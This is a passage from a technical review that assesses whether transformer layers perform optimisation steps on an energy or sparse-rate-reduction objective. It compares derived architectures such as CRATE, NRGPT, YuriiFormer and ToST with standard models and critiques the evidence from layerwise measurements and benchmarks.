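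The other two identifications are also loose. A change of coordinates applies the same matrix B to both tokens, which makes the score zᵢᵀBᵀBzⱼ, and a score with unrelated query and key matrices does not have this form. In the MLP, the second matrix is usually d × 4d, so it is not a square matrix acting on a gradient of length d. For the MLP to compute a gradient, its second matrix would have to be the transpose of the first, as in NRGPT and causal energy minimisation.

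Zimin and colleagues say they do not see transformers as "consistently minimizing or maximizing a fixed energy", because learned value matrices can attract tokens, repel them or do both. They call their optimisation methods design analogies and do not expect the usual theoretical guarantees to carry over. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same interaction energy, describes attention as a learned source of negative gradients. Attention with identity matrices gives the positive gradient, but either sign is valid when the value matrix V is unconstrained.

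NRGPT's η is also free in its general form, but Dehmamy and colleagues say which choices guarantee descent. Without normalisation, the symmetric part of η must have no negative eigenvalues. With normalisation and a fixed η, they find only the diagonal solution described above. Xu and colleagues test preconditioners made of a positive diagonal matrix plus a symmetric low-rank correction. The correction can have negative eigenvalues, so only the version without it is guaranteed to be positive definite.

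### How the derived models perform

Dehmamy and colleagues compared NRGPT with an ordinary GPT and a recurrent GPT on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The recurrent GPT also runs a single block repeatedly, but one not derived from an energy. The models had equal width, but the GPT had 124 million parameters and the other two had 85 and 90 million. The mean validation loss (error in predicting the next token, so lower is better) was 2.921 for the GPT, 3.454 for the recurrent GPT and 3.467 for NRGPT. Almost all of the gap between the GPT and NRGPT therefore comes from reusing one block.

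The models had about 125 million parameters each, and their best losses were 2.93, 3.08 and 3.30. The energy form's loss was 0.22 higher than that of recurrence alone, though NRGPT was also more sensitive to training settings, and a better search over those settings might narrow the difference. Dehmamy and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions that make the updates true gradient descent do not necessarily produce the best models.

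They also measured the energy on ListOps, a set of nested arithmetic problems, with η fixed to the identity and the block run for 30 iterations. Every trajectory ended with a lower energy than it started with, although individual tokens fluctuated along the way. In another model, with 100 iterations and no constraint on η, the energy stabilized. The evidence is weaker for language models. In *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026) used a version with six iterations and a learned η to predict how long people take to read each word. They report that the energy often fell between iterations, but note that nothing in their model requires it to.

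Xu and colleagues trained their layers on SlimPajama, a mixed text collection, and compared them with Llama-style models of 86 to 162 million parameters that had the same dimensions and were trained on the same number of tokens. Replacing ordinary attention with the tied version halved the attention parameters and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only slightly. Tying the MLP hurt performance more. A model built entirely from derived layers, with two gradient steps in each, performed about as well as its baseline with fewer parameters, after Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both. Good performance depended on adding a diagonal matrix to QᵀK, which the energy allows but a standard head does not have.

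Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the optimisation reading. If a layer takes a gradient step on an energy, a second step on the same energy might help. Taking two steps instead of one consistently improved the derived layers, while applying an ordinary attention or MLP layer twice brought little or no gain. Both changes add computation without adding parameters, so the comparison controls for the extra computation. However, three or more steps gave no consistent improvement in the language models, and the experiment measured perplexity, not whether the energy fell. Learned preconditioners made little difference.

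YuriiFormer keeps the ordinary attention and MLP modules and changes how their outputs accumulate. In Nesterov's accelerated method, each token has a velocity v as well as a position x. The method evaluates the gradient at a point slightly ahead and then updates both. For the attention half of a block, the rule is

v ← βv + γ Attn(x + μv)

x ← x + v

with learned numbers β, γ and μ, and the MLP half follows the same pattern. Setting μ to zero gives Polyak's heavy-ball method, which has momentum but does not look ahead. The baseline is nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of GPT, which Zimin and colleagues interpret as plain gradient descent. TinyStories is a collection of simple stories. The table gives the lowest validation loss of each model.

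| Data and model size | nanoGPT | Heavy ball | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 124M | 1.106 | 1.083 | 1.078 |
| OpenWebText, 124M | 2.990 | 2.925 | 2.920 |
| OpenWebText, 354M | 2.758 | 2.705 | 2.702 |

The models in each row were trained on the same batches in the same order, for the same number of steps, with one attention and one MLP evaluation per block. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Nesterov's method raised accuracy from 30.0% to 31.8% for the smaller model and from 35.5% to 36.8% for the larger. The stated parameter counts leave out a separate embedding table that the momentum models learn to set each token's initial velocity. This table adds 38.6 million parameters to the smaller model and 51.5 million to the larger, so the models compared are less closely matched in size than they appear.

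### Does a gain from momentum show gradient descent?

If ordinary blocks took gradient steps, an improvement from momentum would be unsurprising, since momentum speeds up descent when successive gradients roughly agree. But momentum could also help by changing the architecture. Ren and colleagues, who built similar layers, expand the recursion and show that each token becomes a weighted sum of its starting value and the outputs of all earlier layers. Momentum thus adds skip connections, as well as a second vector in which a token can carry information. Either change might improve a network even if its layers don't take gradient steps.

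The details of the YuriiFormer experiments favour this more modest explanation. Nesterov's method differs from the heavy ball method by looking ahead, which contributes at most 0.005 to the improvements in the table. Zimin and colleagues also tried a variant based on the equations of motion in physics that subtracts the attention and MLP outputs from the velocity instead of adding them. It reached 1.080 on TinyStories, almost the same as Nesterov's 1.078. The variant differs in other ways too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the sign, but it suggests that training can adapt the matrices to either sign.

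The extra embedding table probably does not account for the whole gain. Ren and colleagues started momentum at zero, without such a table, and still lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model on MiniPile, a small mixed text collection, from 2.440 to 2.424. Their improvement is smaller, but their data and gating also differ, so comparing the two results does not show how much the table contributes.

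Nesterov's guarantee of faster convergence applies to many steps on one smooth convex function. YuriiFormer takes 12 or 24 steps, with new matrices at every layer, on energies that are neither fixed nor convex. The gain is good evidence that the analogy is useful for design. It adds very little to Claim 3, that ordinary transformers do something like optimisation across their layers, because none of these experiments tested whether a stated energy falls from layer to layer in the baseline.

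### Several objectives for one block

Two functions with the same gradient everywhere differ only by a constant, so an update that is exactly a plain gradient step determines its objective up to a constant. The variety of objectives must therefore come from differences in how the derivations get from an objective to a block. Only some hold the other tokens fixed. Some rescale the gradient. For one token x with the rest fixed, Σⱼ exp(zⱼᵀx) and its logarithm have gradients that differ only by a positive factor, so either can account for the direction of the same step. Others approximate or relax the result afterwards. For example, *p-Laplacian Transformer* (2023) starts from a functional that penalises differences between tokens, obtains attention with identical queries and keys, and then lets them differ to match the usual formula.

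CRATE's derived attention step uses one matrix per head, so it already satisfies the tying that the log-sum-exp energy requires. With γ = 1, the derived layer is exactly a gradient step of size 1 on that energy for each token, with the other tokens held fixed. The update that raised the compression term in the toy experiment by Hu and colleagues is therefore an exact descent step for a different objective, the log-sum-exp energy.

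The objectives also differ in where they move the tokens. Under the log-sum-exp energy, a token's length grows without limit. For tokens of fixed length, *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) finds that maximising an interaction energy gathers all the tokens at a single point, and that reversing the sign of the value matrix turns maximisation into minimisation. A penalty on differences between tokens is lowest when they are all identical, and the expansion term in sparse rate reduction is there to prevent this collapse. Knowing only that a block has the form of softmax attention is therefore not enough to tell whether it is meant to merge the tokens or keep them apart.

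The derivations also don't confirm one another as independent measurements would. Dehmamy and colleagues say they start from the transformer's structure and look for an energy whose gradient resembles it, and Zimin and colleagues also start from the existing block. Because both groups knew which formula they wanted, their success shows that attention is compatible with many energies, which is much weaker than showing that it minimises one of them. CRATE's derivation starts from an assumption about how tokens should be distributed, so it could more easily have failed to reach attention, but it needed heavy approximation to get there. Finding out which objective a trained network improves, if any, requires computing the candidates layer by layer on real inputs, and a step that lowers one may raise another.

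## Measurements and altered updates in trained white-box networks

Claim 2 is that networks of specially derived blocks show layerwise descent after ordinary training. CRATE allows a direct test of this claim because its objective can be computed at each layer from the learned weights. Two groups have made such measurements, and their results seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues found that trained networks mostly compress and sparsify their tokens as depth increases, and that training strengthens the effect. Hu and colleagues found that the objective improved over most layers of an untrained network, and that training made its value worse at nearly every layer.

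### What the two groups measured

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE on ImageNet and measured, at every layer, the compression term Rᶜ of the tokens leaving attention and the share of nonzero entries in the tokens leaving the ISTA step. They computed both for each image and averaged over 1,000 images. In CRATE-Small, both usually fell from one layer to the next. One exception was the last layer, where the share of nonzero entries rose. They attribute the rise to the linear classifier applied to the last layer's output, and suggest that the network has to mix its sparse features there because different classes share some of them.

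The other three model sizes behaved similarly, and models with more layers tended to improve the two measures further. The blocks did little to improve either measure in an untrained network, but they became much more effective during training. Yu and colleagues conclude that the networks "indeed learn to optimize the designed objective".

These plots cover only two of the objective's three terms. They omit R, which is higher when tokens fill many directions. In the earlier example with one token on each axis, halving the length of both tokens cuts Rᶜ from 1.00 to 0.32 bits and leaves the number of nonzero entries unchanged. Neither plotted measure gets worse, but R falls from 1.58 to 0.58 bits, so R − Rᶜ falls from 0.58 to 0.26 bits and the objective gets worse.

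Hu and colleagues measured the whole expression

λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z; U) − R(Z)

at the output of each layer, with λ = 0.1. This is the negative of sparse rate reduction, so lower values are better. Their networks had 12 layers, six heads and tokens of 384 numbers. They trained them on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and evaluated the expression on the training images at several stages of training.

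Before training, the value fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. As training went on, the value at each layer increased, with rare exceptions in the last few layers of CRATE-C, the version that follows the derivation literally. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses too much and loses useful information, and that training relaxes the compression to keep the information needed for classification.

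### How much of the conflict is real

Hu and colleagues report that the objective rises at one layer between two stages of training, whereas layerwise descent means that it falls from one layer to the next within one network. This difference explains part of the conflict. If training moved the values at three successive layers from 10, 8 and 6 to 20, 15 and 11, every layer would score worse than before, but the value would still fall with depth, and by larger steps. The rise therefore does not refute Claim 2, but it does count against the idea that training teaches the network to reach better values of the objective. Hu and colleagues claim incremental optimisation only for networks at initialisation.

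The choice of which terms to plot could explain more of it, because both measures that Yu and colleagues plotted can improve while R falls enough to worsen the full objective.

Adding the three terms together also requires choosing values for ε and λ, which the trained network does not determine. In the code, the free output matrix W replaces the factor containing ε, so ε no longer appears in the network and has to be chosen to measure Rᶜ. The weight λ also has to be chosen, because the λ in the ISTA step weights the ℓ1 norm in a Lasso rather than the number of nonzero entries.

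Hu and colleagues set γ = 1, and with λ = 0.1 the count of nonzero entries can then easily dominate the total. For a token of 384 numbers with a mean square of 1, half of them nonzero, the sparsity term is 19.2. In natural-log units, such tokens contribute at most 3.9 each to R and, if the six subspaces are orthogonal, at most 12.5 each to Rᶜ. Changing the share of nonzero entries by ten percentage points changes the total by 3.8 per token, which is about the most R could contribute.

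If sparsity did dominate, the conflict would be harder to dismiss, because training would have made tokens denser on CIFAR and sparser on ImageNet. The cause would have to lie in the data, the models or the training procedure, all of which differed. Separate curves for the three terms on CIFAR would show whether sparsity dominated.

The two groups also disagree about untrained networks, which Yu and colleagues found ineffective. A rough calculation suggests that an untrained network could improve the full expression, Rᶜ − R, without organising its tokens. With 196 random Gaussian tokens, six orthogonal subspaces and the sizes above, R is about 730 and Rᶜ about 980, so the difference is about 250. If all the tokens became identical but kept the same length, R would fall to about 7 and Rᶜ to about 28, and the difference would be only about 22. The objective includes R to prevent this collapse,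 but R does so only when the tokens already belong to separate subspaces. Random tokens have components in all six subspaces, and each component adds to Rᶜ, so the collapse lowers Rᶜ more than it lowers R.

ReLU makes tokens more alike, so a partial collapse could plausibly explain the early fall. The direction of the attention step is a less plausible explanation, because all four variants that Hu and colleagues tested showed the same pattern, including CRATE-N, which reverses the sign of that step.

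### A measure that changes with depth

A more basic difficulty affects both sets of plots. Each layer of CRATE has its own subspaces and dictionary, so the function on the vertical axis changes from layer to layer. Let Z and U be the tokens and subspaces at one layer, and Z′ and U′ those at the next. The plotted change in Rᶜ splits into two parts:

Rᶜ(Z′; U′) − Rᶜ(Z; U) = [Rᶜ(Z′; U′) − Rᶜ(Z; U′)] + [Rᶜ(Z; U′) − Rᶜ(Z; U)]

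The first bracket is the effect of moving the tokens. The second is the effect of switching to new subspaces with the tokens fixed, and is unrelated to optimising the tokens.

For example, let γ = 1 and put one token at (1, 0). Its Rᶜ is 0.58 bits if the subspaces are the two diagonals of the plane and 0.50 bits if they are the two axes. A network with the diagonals in one layer and the axes in the next would appear to compress the token even if it left the token unchanged. The lengths of the columns of Uₖ can have a larger effect, because the code does not constrain them to 1. Halving the vector that spans the first axis lowers the token's Rᶜ from 0.50 to 0.16 bits. Yu and colleagues normalise the columns before they plot the angles between subspaces, but they do not mention doing so when they measure Rᶜ.

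Their sparsity curve does not have this problem because counting zeros requires no learned parameters, so the gradual fall in nonzero entries is the firmer of their two results. Its cause is uncertain, though, because Li and colleagues also found sparsity in ordinary transformers, even after training on random labels.

A fairer test of Rᶜ would use the same layer's subspaces before and after that layer's attention step. Hu and colleagues did this in their toy experiment with random weights, but neither group reports it for a trained network. A single set of subspaces would not work for the whole stack, because the dictionary step moves the tokens into new coordinates at every layer. Even if every layer passed the fairer test, this would show only that each layer improves its own function. Shlezinger and colleagues distinguish this structural kind of interpretability from solving one problem.

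The training loss measures only classification, so training does not necessarily fit the subspaces to the tokens. A low Rᶜ can also mean that they fit badly. For example, Rᶜ is zero if every subspace is perpendicular to every token.

Yu and colleagues show that the learned subspaces are approximately incoherent and become more so in later layers, which they present as evidence that the subspaces are as the theory requires. The trend with depth is interesting, but incoherence alone is weak evidence of fit. Two random directions in 384 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.05, and the angles between subspaces do not depend on where the tokens lie. Measuring how much of each token lies in a single subspace would be more informative.

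### Changing the update

Changing the update also tests the optimisation reading. Hu and colleagues did this first in their untrained attention-only stack. Exact gradient descent lowered Rᶜ across the layers, so the experiment can detect descent when the update is right. Descent with the truncated inverse raised Rᶜ, as did descent on the quadratic part of the truncation alone, with or without the softmax.

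The truncation was therefore enough to reverse the direction on these inputs. This is expected if the Gaussian entries had variance 1, because the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix Cₖ would then be around 480, and the series converges only if that eigenvalue is below 1.

They then trained complete networks with different attention updates. The heads together have as many dimensions as a token, so the output matrix U = [U₁, …, U_K] is square and can be transposed or replaced by the identity. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

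| Model | Output matrix | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | U, as derived | 3.94M | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| CRATE-Fix | Random, never trained | 3.94M | 80.73 | – |
| CRATE-N | U, with the sign reversed | 3.94M | 81.52 | 55.11 |
| CRATE-Identity | Identity | 3.94M | 83.18 | – |
| CRATE-T | Transpose of U | 3.94M | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| CRATE | Free | 5.71M | 86.67 | 62.40 |

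CRATE-C, the literal derivation, did worst on both datasets. Extra parameters explain little of the gap between it and CRATE, since CRATE-T has the same number of parameters as CRATE-C and comes within 1.2 points of CRATE on CIFAR-10.

Hu and colleagues credit CRATE-N's 4.65-point advantage over CRATE-C to its following the objective more faithfully. This is hard to accept because variants that were not derived as steps on Rᶜ also improved. An untrained random output matrix gained 3.86 points, and the identity matrix gained 6.31. CRATE-T, which uses the transpose of U, improved too. In the derivation, U carries the head outputs back into the tokens' own coordinates, which its transpose generally does not do. Every departure from the literal update helped, whether or not it served the objective, so the simplest reading is that the derived output matrix hurts performance.

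One possible reason is that a literal head adds to each token a blend of tokens in the same coordinates it read them from, which tends to make tokens more alike. A different output matrix lets the head write to other coordinates, and a reversed sign removes what the tokens share. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the more faithful CRATE-N performs worse than CRATE-T, and they call for a closer study of what each component does.

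The two groups also disagree about which sign lowers Rᶜ. In their longer account, Yu and colleagues extend CRATE to an autoencoder, in which an encoder network produces a compact representation of the input and a decoder network reconstructs the input from it. They design the decoder to undo the encoder's compression, and its attention step is Z − MSSA(Z). This is the same update as in CRATE-N, apart from the learned values of the weights. So Yu and colleagues use the minus sign to raise Rᶜ, while Hu and colleagues use it to lower Rᶜ. Comparing accuracy cannot settle the disagreement, but measuring Rᶜ before and after the update, with the same subspaces, could.

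### The objective as a predictor of generalisation

Hu and colleagues also asked whether networks with better values of the objective generalise better. They averaged the full expression over all the layers of each network and compared it with the generalisation gap, which is the validation loss minus the training loss. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of four variants (CRATE, CRATE-C, CRATE-N and CRATE-T), two widths, two batch sizes, two learning rates and two dropout settings. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, so ranking the networks by gap is practically the same as ranking them by validation loss.

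The comparison of the rankings used Kendall's τ. Across all pairs of networks, this is the share that the two quantities rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

For the 32 narrower networks, of width 384, τ was 0.445. The best rival measure, the inverse margin, had a τ of 0.415. The margin is roughly how clearly a network prefers the correct class to the runner-up. If there are no ties, the two coefficients correspond to agreement on about 72% and 71% of the 496 pairs of networks, a difference of seven or eight pairs.

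The lead also depends on the width and the averaging method. The table also includes a measure of flatness, which is based on how much random noise can be added to the weights before the training loss rises noticeably. "Averaged τ" is the mean of four coefficients, each computed from networks that differ in only one setting.

| Measure | τ, width 384 | Averaged τ, width 384 | τ, width 768 | Averaged τ, width 768 |
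|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse rate reduction | 0.445 | 0.362 | 0.407 | 0.313 |
| Inverse margin | 0.415 | 0.276 | 0.173 | 0.167 |
| Flatness | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.337 | 0.409 |

Sparse rate reduction is a respectable predictor within the CRATE family, and it is the only one of the three that stays above 0.3 in every column. Hu and colleagues also say that a coefficient closer to one indicates a stronger causal relationship. This does not follow, because the settings they varied can affect the objective and the generalisation gap separately. At width 384, the coefficient was 0.714 among networks that differed only in variant and −0.067 among those that differed only in batch size. Changing the variant replaces the attention update, so it can alter the tokens' coding rates and, independently, the network's ability to classify. With only four variants, the same few contrasts also recur across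 all the other settings, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

Changing the objective's value directly is a better test of causation. Hu and colleagues added the objective to the training loss as a penalty with a small coefficient, and blocked the gradient between layers so that each layer's penalty would change only that layer's weights. Computing the penalty at every layer took a lot of computation, so they applied it to one layer at a time.

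Penalising the last layer raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.74 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.10 to 1.13 on CIFAR-100. CRATE-C, the weakest model, gained the most, while CRATE gained 0.12 points on each dataset. The figures include no estimate of the variation between runs, and differences of a tenth of a point could easily be noise.

The penalty's effect also depended on the choice of layer. Across six choices of layer and four variants on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy in 16 of 24 cases and lowered it in seven. When the penalised layer changed at random during training, accuracy fell for all four variants, by 1.2 to 1.9 points. Constantly changing the target may itself disrupt training, but the result does not fit the simple view that better values of the objective cause better generalisation.

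The penalty may also have changed something other than the property that the objective is meant to capture. The count of nonzero entries has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the penalty as written can act only through the two coding rates. Training can lower one of them, Rᶜ, by shrinking the matrices Uₖ, without arranging the tokens any better.

### Imposing descent during training

If ordinary training does not produce layerwise descent, one can require it. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues do so with constraints on the task loss. Let Lₗ be the average loss when the network makes its prediction from the output of layer l. Each layer must then satisfy

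Lₗ ≤ (1 − α)Lₗ₋₁

with α between 0 and 1. When α is 0.2, every layer has to remove at least a fifth of the loss that remains. This is a demanding schedule, since 24 such layers would leave less than half a percent of the initial loss. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues therefore also allow violations at a price, which keeps the problem solvable.

All layers of a classifier share one read-out, a linear map followed by a softmax, so that a loss can be computed at each layer. A separate upper limit on the first layer's loss prevents the network from meeting the constraints by starting from an artificially bad prediction.

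Training uses a primal-dual method. Each constraint has a multiplier μₗ ≥ 0, and the combined objective is

L_final + Σₗ μₗ(Lₗ − (1 − α)Lₗ₋₁)

Each round adjusts the weights to lower this expression and then adjusts the multipliers. A multiplier grows while its layer violates the constraint and shrinks towards zero once the layer satisfies it, so training focuses most on the layers that fail to improve. The method needs little extra memory or computation because it reuses the outputs of an ordinary forward pass. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues prove that, as the number of layers grows, the best loss reached at any layer comes close to the optimum if the network is expressive enough and the constraints are feasible.

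The experiments cover ordinary networks and several unrolled ones, including DUST (Deep Unfolded Sequential Transformer), a video network whose layers alternate an attention step with an ISTA-like step. On surveillance footage, the reconstruction loss of DUST models with three, five and seven layers fell steadily from layer to layer when they were trained with the constraints, but not when they were trained normally. This is direct evidence that deriving a layer from an optimisation algorithm does not make the task loss fall layer by layer.

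The contrast was just as clear in RoBERTa, the film-review classifier whose loss had spiked at the 19th layer. With the constraints, its loss descended smoothly when averaged over many reviews. For individual reviews in a model trained with α = 0.2, the loss fell in only 70.8% of the steps between layers.

Constrained models were also more accurate on corrupted input. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. When the noise was 1.65 times the embeddings' standard deviation, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 65% with α at 0 to more than 75% with α at 0.5. The same change in α lowered accuracy on clean reviews by less than 0.3 points. The constrained model also did better when the team replaced random characters and deleted random words. The benefit was smaller on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

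The largest model they tried was Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it to follow instructions, once with the constraints and once without, and GPT-5 compared the two versions' answers. After a correction for answer length, the constrained model won 50% of the comparisons on clean input. It won 69.93% when noise of 1.5 standard deviations affected every token, including those the model had generated itself. In one example, the prompt asked for the parts of a reinforcement-learning system that plays Atari games. The unconstrained model listed a keyboard, several monitors, a mouse and eventually a moose, while the constrained model gave a coherent answer.

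These results show that a form of layerwise descent is achievable and sometimes useful. However, the constraints also train intermediate layers to make usable predictions, which could make a network more robust even if the loss did not fall at every layer. A control that trained the read-out at every layer without requiring a decrease would help to separate this effect from that of the descent itself. The primal-dual training can also fail to converge to a solution that meets the constraints. In three settings, this left a seven-layer DUST model with a reconstruction error above 130, while its unconstrained counterpart stayed below 20.

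The important limitation for Claim 2 is that these models descend on the task loss. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues neither constrain nor plot the energy behind an unrolled transformer, but write that its forward pass should descend on that energy "by construction". This is hard to reconcile with their own warning about learned parameters. The unrolled transformer of Yang, Huang and Wipf, which has such an energy, was also among the models that the constraints helped least on text, so there is no evidence here that a derived architecture is especially well suited to layerwise descent.

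The same method could in principle constrain a derived energy instead. But the energy depends on the weights, so training could satisfy the constraints by changing the energy while barely changing the tokens. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues ran into a related problem even when constraining the task loss. When they let DUST learn the two coefficients that weight the terms of its derived objective, the network met the descent constraints trivially by setting one coefficient to zero, so they had to fix both by hand.

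## Accuracy, scale and interpretability of the white-box models

Papers on white-box transformers usually report benchmark scores alongside their derivations. These scores measure how well the trained weights perform a task, so they can show that a derived architecture is usable and that its tied weights do not reduce accuracy too much. They are at most indirect evidence about the objective behind the derivation, which training does not optimize directly. Interpretability is a separate claim and needs its own tests.

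### The 2023 ImageNet results

Yu and colleagues trained four sizes of CRATE on ImageNet and compared them with two sizes of ViT, the standard vision transformer. The table shows their accuracy in percent. For the last two columns, they trained the ImageNet models further on CIFAR-100 and on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a collection of cat and dog photographs.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
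|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.09M | 66.7 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.12M | 69.2 | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.80M | 70.8 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.64M | 71.3 | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.72M | 71.5 | 81.8 | 88.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.05M | 72.4 | 83.2 | 88.6 |

"White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction" reports that CRATE performs similarly to ViT with a similar number of parameters, and its abstract calls the performance "very close". That description is reasonable for CRATE-Base and ViT-Small, which differ by 1.6 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, though by 3.3 on Pets. It does not fit the smallest models, since CRATE-Tiny trails ViT-Tiny by 4.8 points on ImageNet. Even CRATE-Large, with more than 13 times as many parameters as ViT-Tiny, scores 0.2 points below it on ImageNet.

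Yu and colleagues also call CRATE's scaling behaviour promising, but going from Base to Large more than triples the number of parameters and adds only half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on CRATE, later described this as diminishing returns.

The ViT baselines were not strong either. *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) lists 79.8% ImageNet accuracy for a ViT-Small trained with a 2021 recipe, 7.4 points above the ViT-Small of the same size in the 2023 CRATE paper. CRATE might also have gained from a better recipe, so the 2023 table shows that the two designs were close under particular training conditions, not that their best results were close.

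### Scaling up CRATE-α

CRATE-α, whose three changes made the second half of the block resemble an ordinary MLP, scaled much better. Yang and colleagues first trained it on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection, and then on ImageNet. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for different patch sizes. Smaller patches give the network more tokens per image and require more computation.

| Patch width in pixels | CRATE-α-Base (72M) | CRATE-α-Large (254M) |
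|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.5 | 80.2 |
| 16 (Base) or 14 (Large) | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| 8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |

The rise in accuracy from CRATE-Large's 71.3% to 85.1% has several causes, including more data, smaller patches, more parameters and a different block. With the training setup and patch size held fixed, the new block raised accuracy from 68.5% to 76.5% but also roughly tripled the number of parameters.

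In the closest comparison with an ordinary transformer, CRATE-α-Large reached 84.6% accuracy with 210 billion operations per image, while ViT-Large reached 85.2% with 191 billion. CRATE-α has fewer parameters than a ViT of the same width and depth but needs more computation, partly because it takes two ISTA steps per layer.

The largest version, CRATE-α-Huge, has 527 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it to match images from DataComp1B with their captions, keeping the text network's weights fixed. Without training on ImageNet labels, it classified 72.3% of ImageNet images correctly, 2.5 percentage points more than the Large version. An ordinary ViT of the Huge size scored higher, although its training recipe differed somewhat.

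The CRATE group has also adapted the architecture to masked autoencoding, in which a network learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. Yang and colleagues cite this version as evidence that CRATE works for self-supervised learning, which uses no labels.

### Token statistics

The Token Statistics Transformer (ToST), whose attention step is derived from an upper bound on the coding rate, was compared with stronger baselines. ToST-Small, with 22.6 million parameters, reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, while ViT-Small reached 79.8% and XCiT-Small, another efficient transformer, reached 80.5%. ToST-Medium, with 68.1 million parameters, reached 80.3%, compared with 81.5% for the somewhat larger XCiT-Medium and 81.8% for ViT-Base, which is also somewhat larger.

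ToST's main advantage is its efficiency. On inputs of about 8,000 tokens, its base language model took 46% of the time and 24% of the memory that GPT-2 needed. On Long-Range Arena, a set of tasks with long inputs, ToST averaged 59.9, slightly above the ordinary transformer's 59.2. S4, a state-space model that does not use attention, averaged 84.0.

### Language models

Several groups have trained white-box models to predict the next token on OpenWebText, usually comparing them with the smallest GPT-2. The table combines results from Yang and colleagues and from *Token Statistics Transformer*; lower losses are better. Their GPT-2 baselines differ by only 0.01 in loss, so the two sets of results should be roughly comparable.

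| Model | Parameters | Validation or test loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 2.84–2.85 |
| CRATE | 60M | 3.37 |
| CRATE-α-Small | 57M | 3.28 |
| CRATE-α-Base | 120M | 3.14 |
| ToST-Base | 110M | 3.20 |
| ToST-Medium | 304M | 2.88 |
| ToST-Large | 655M | 2.72 |

At around 110 to 120 million parameters, the white-box models trail GPT-2 by about 0.3 or more. ToST needed 304 million parameters to come close to GPT-2. These gaps may overstate the disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues stopped their runs after 80% and 55% of the planned steps, and ToST used training settings chosen for GPT-2.

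In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed the MLP and kept only attention and skip connections. They report performance "close to that of standard transformer architectures such as GPT-2 and CRATE". This is a loose standard for language modeling, because the losses of GPT-2 and CRATE in the table differ by about 0.5. They say they were testing their theory of the components, not aiming for the best scores.

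Some derivations also restrict how engineers can scale a model. *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer* (2026) studies a white-box language model whose intermediate values are meant to be probability distributions. A standard method for transferring training settings from small models to large ones would rescale these values, so they could no longer be read as probability distributions. With a modified method, the model beat BERT, an older language model, at predicting masked words and came close to the Universal Transformer.

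### How large is large?

ToST-Large and CRATE-α-Huge are the largest models in these comparisons, and both are small for their time. Yang and colleagues mention an ordinary ViT with 22 billion parameters and an image model, EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion, which are about 42 and 34 times the size of CRATE-α-Huge. The gap in image data is probably smaller, since CRATE-α-Huge processed about three billion training samples.

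The gap in training data is also large for language models. ToST's stated batch size, context length and number of steps imply about 295 billion training tokens, counting repeats. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model from the same year, has 12 times as many parameters as ToST-Large, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. GPT-2, which ToST is compared with, dates from 2019.

A newer model has not closed this gap. In *Structured Token Statistics Transformer*, Zhou and Yang (2026) trained a language model with 110 million parameters on 48 million tokens, including repeats, and they present their results as preliminary. The published scores therefore show that white-box models can work at moderate scale, but not how they would compare with ordinary transformers at the scale of current systems.

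### Why a good score cannot confirm the objective

Most of the evidence suggests that CRATE becomes more accurate when it departs from its derivation. The free output matrix in CRATE and the three changes in CRATE-α are all departures, and each raised accuracy by several points. If CRATE classified well because its layers optimise sparse rate reduction, one would expect accuracy to improve when the network followed the derivation more closely.

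ToST, for example, replaces CRATE's ISTA step with an ordinary MLP. It also normalises the formula that estimates which subspace each token belongs to, although the Gaussian model behind that formula does not require this. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on CIFAR-10 with either change, both or neither.

| Second half of the block | Without the normalisation | With it |
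|---|---|---|
| ISTA step | 80.6 | 87.4 |
| Ordinary MLP | 85.2 | 91.2 |

The published model uses both changes and scores 10.6 points higher than the version closest to the derivation, so the derivation and the objective behind it do not fully explain the model's accuracy.

Some departures may still help because they optimize the objective better. Testing this would require measuring the objective before and after the change. Low accuracy would not refute the objective, because the approximations might be the cause.

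Zhou and Yang come closer to a fair test by changing only one step of the model to make it more faithful. ToST's attention records the average square of each projected coordinate, but not how the coordinates vary together. Zhou and Yang also record the average product within pairs of coordinates. For the same tokens, projections and group assignments, this gives an upper bound on the compression term that is at least as tight as ToST's, and strictly tighter whenever any of those average products is nonzero. They matched the models' dimensions, initial weights and training settings.

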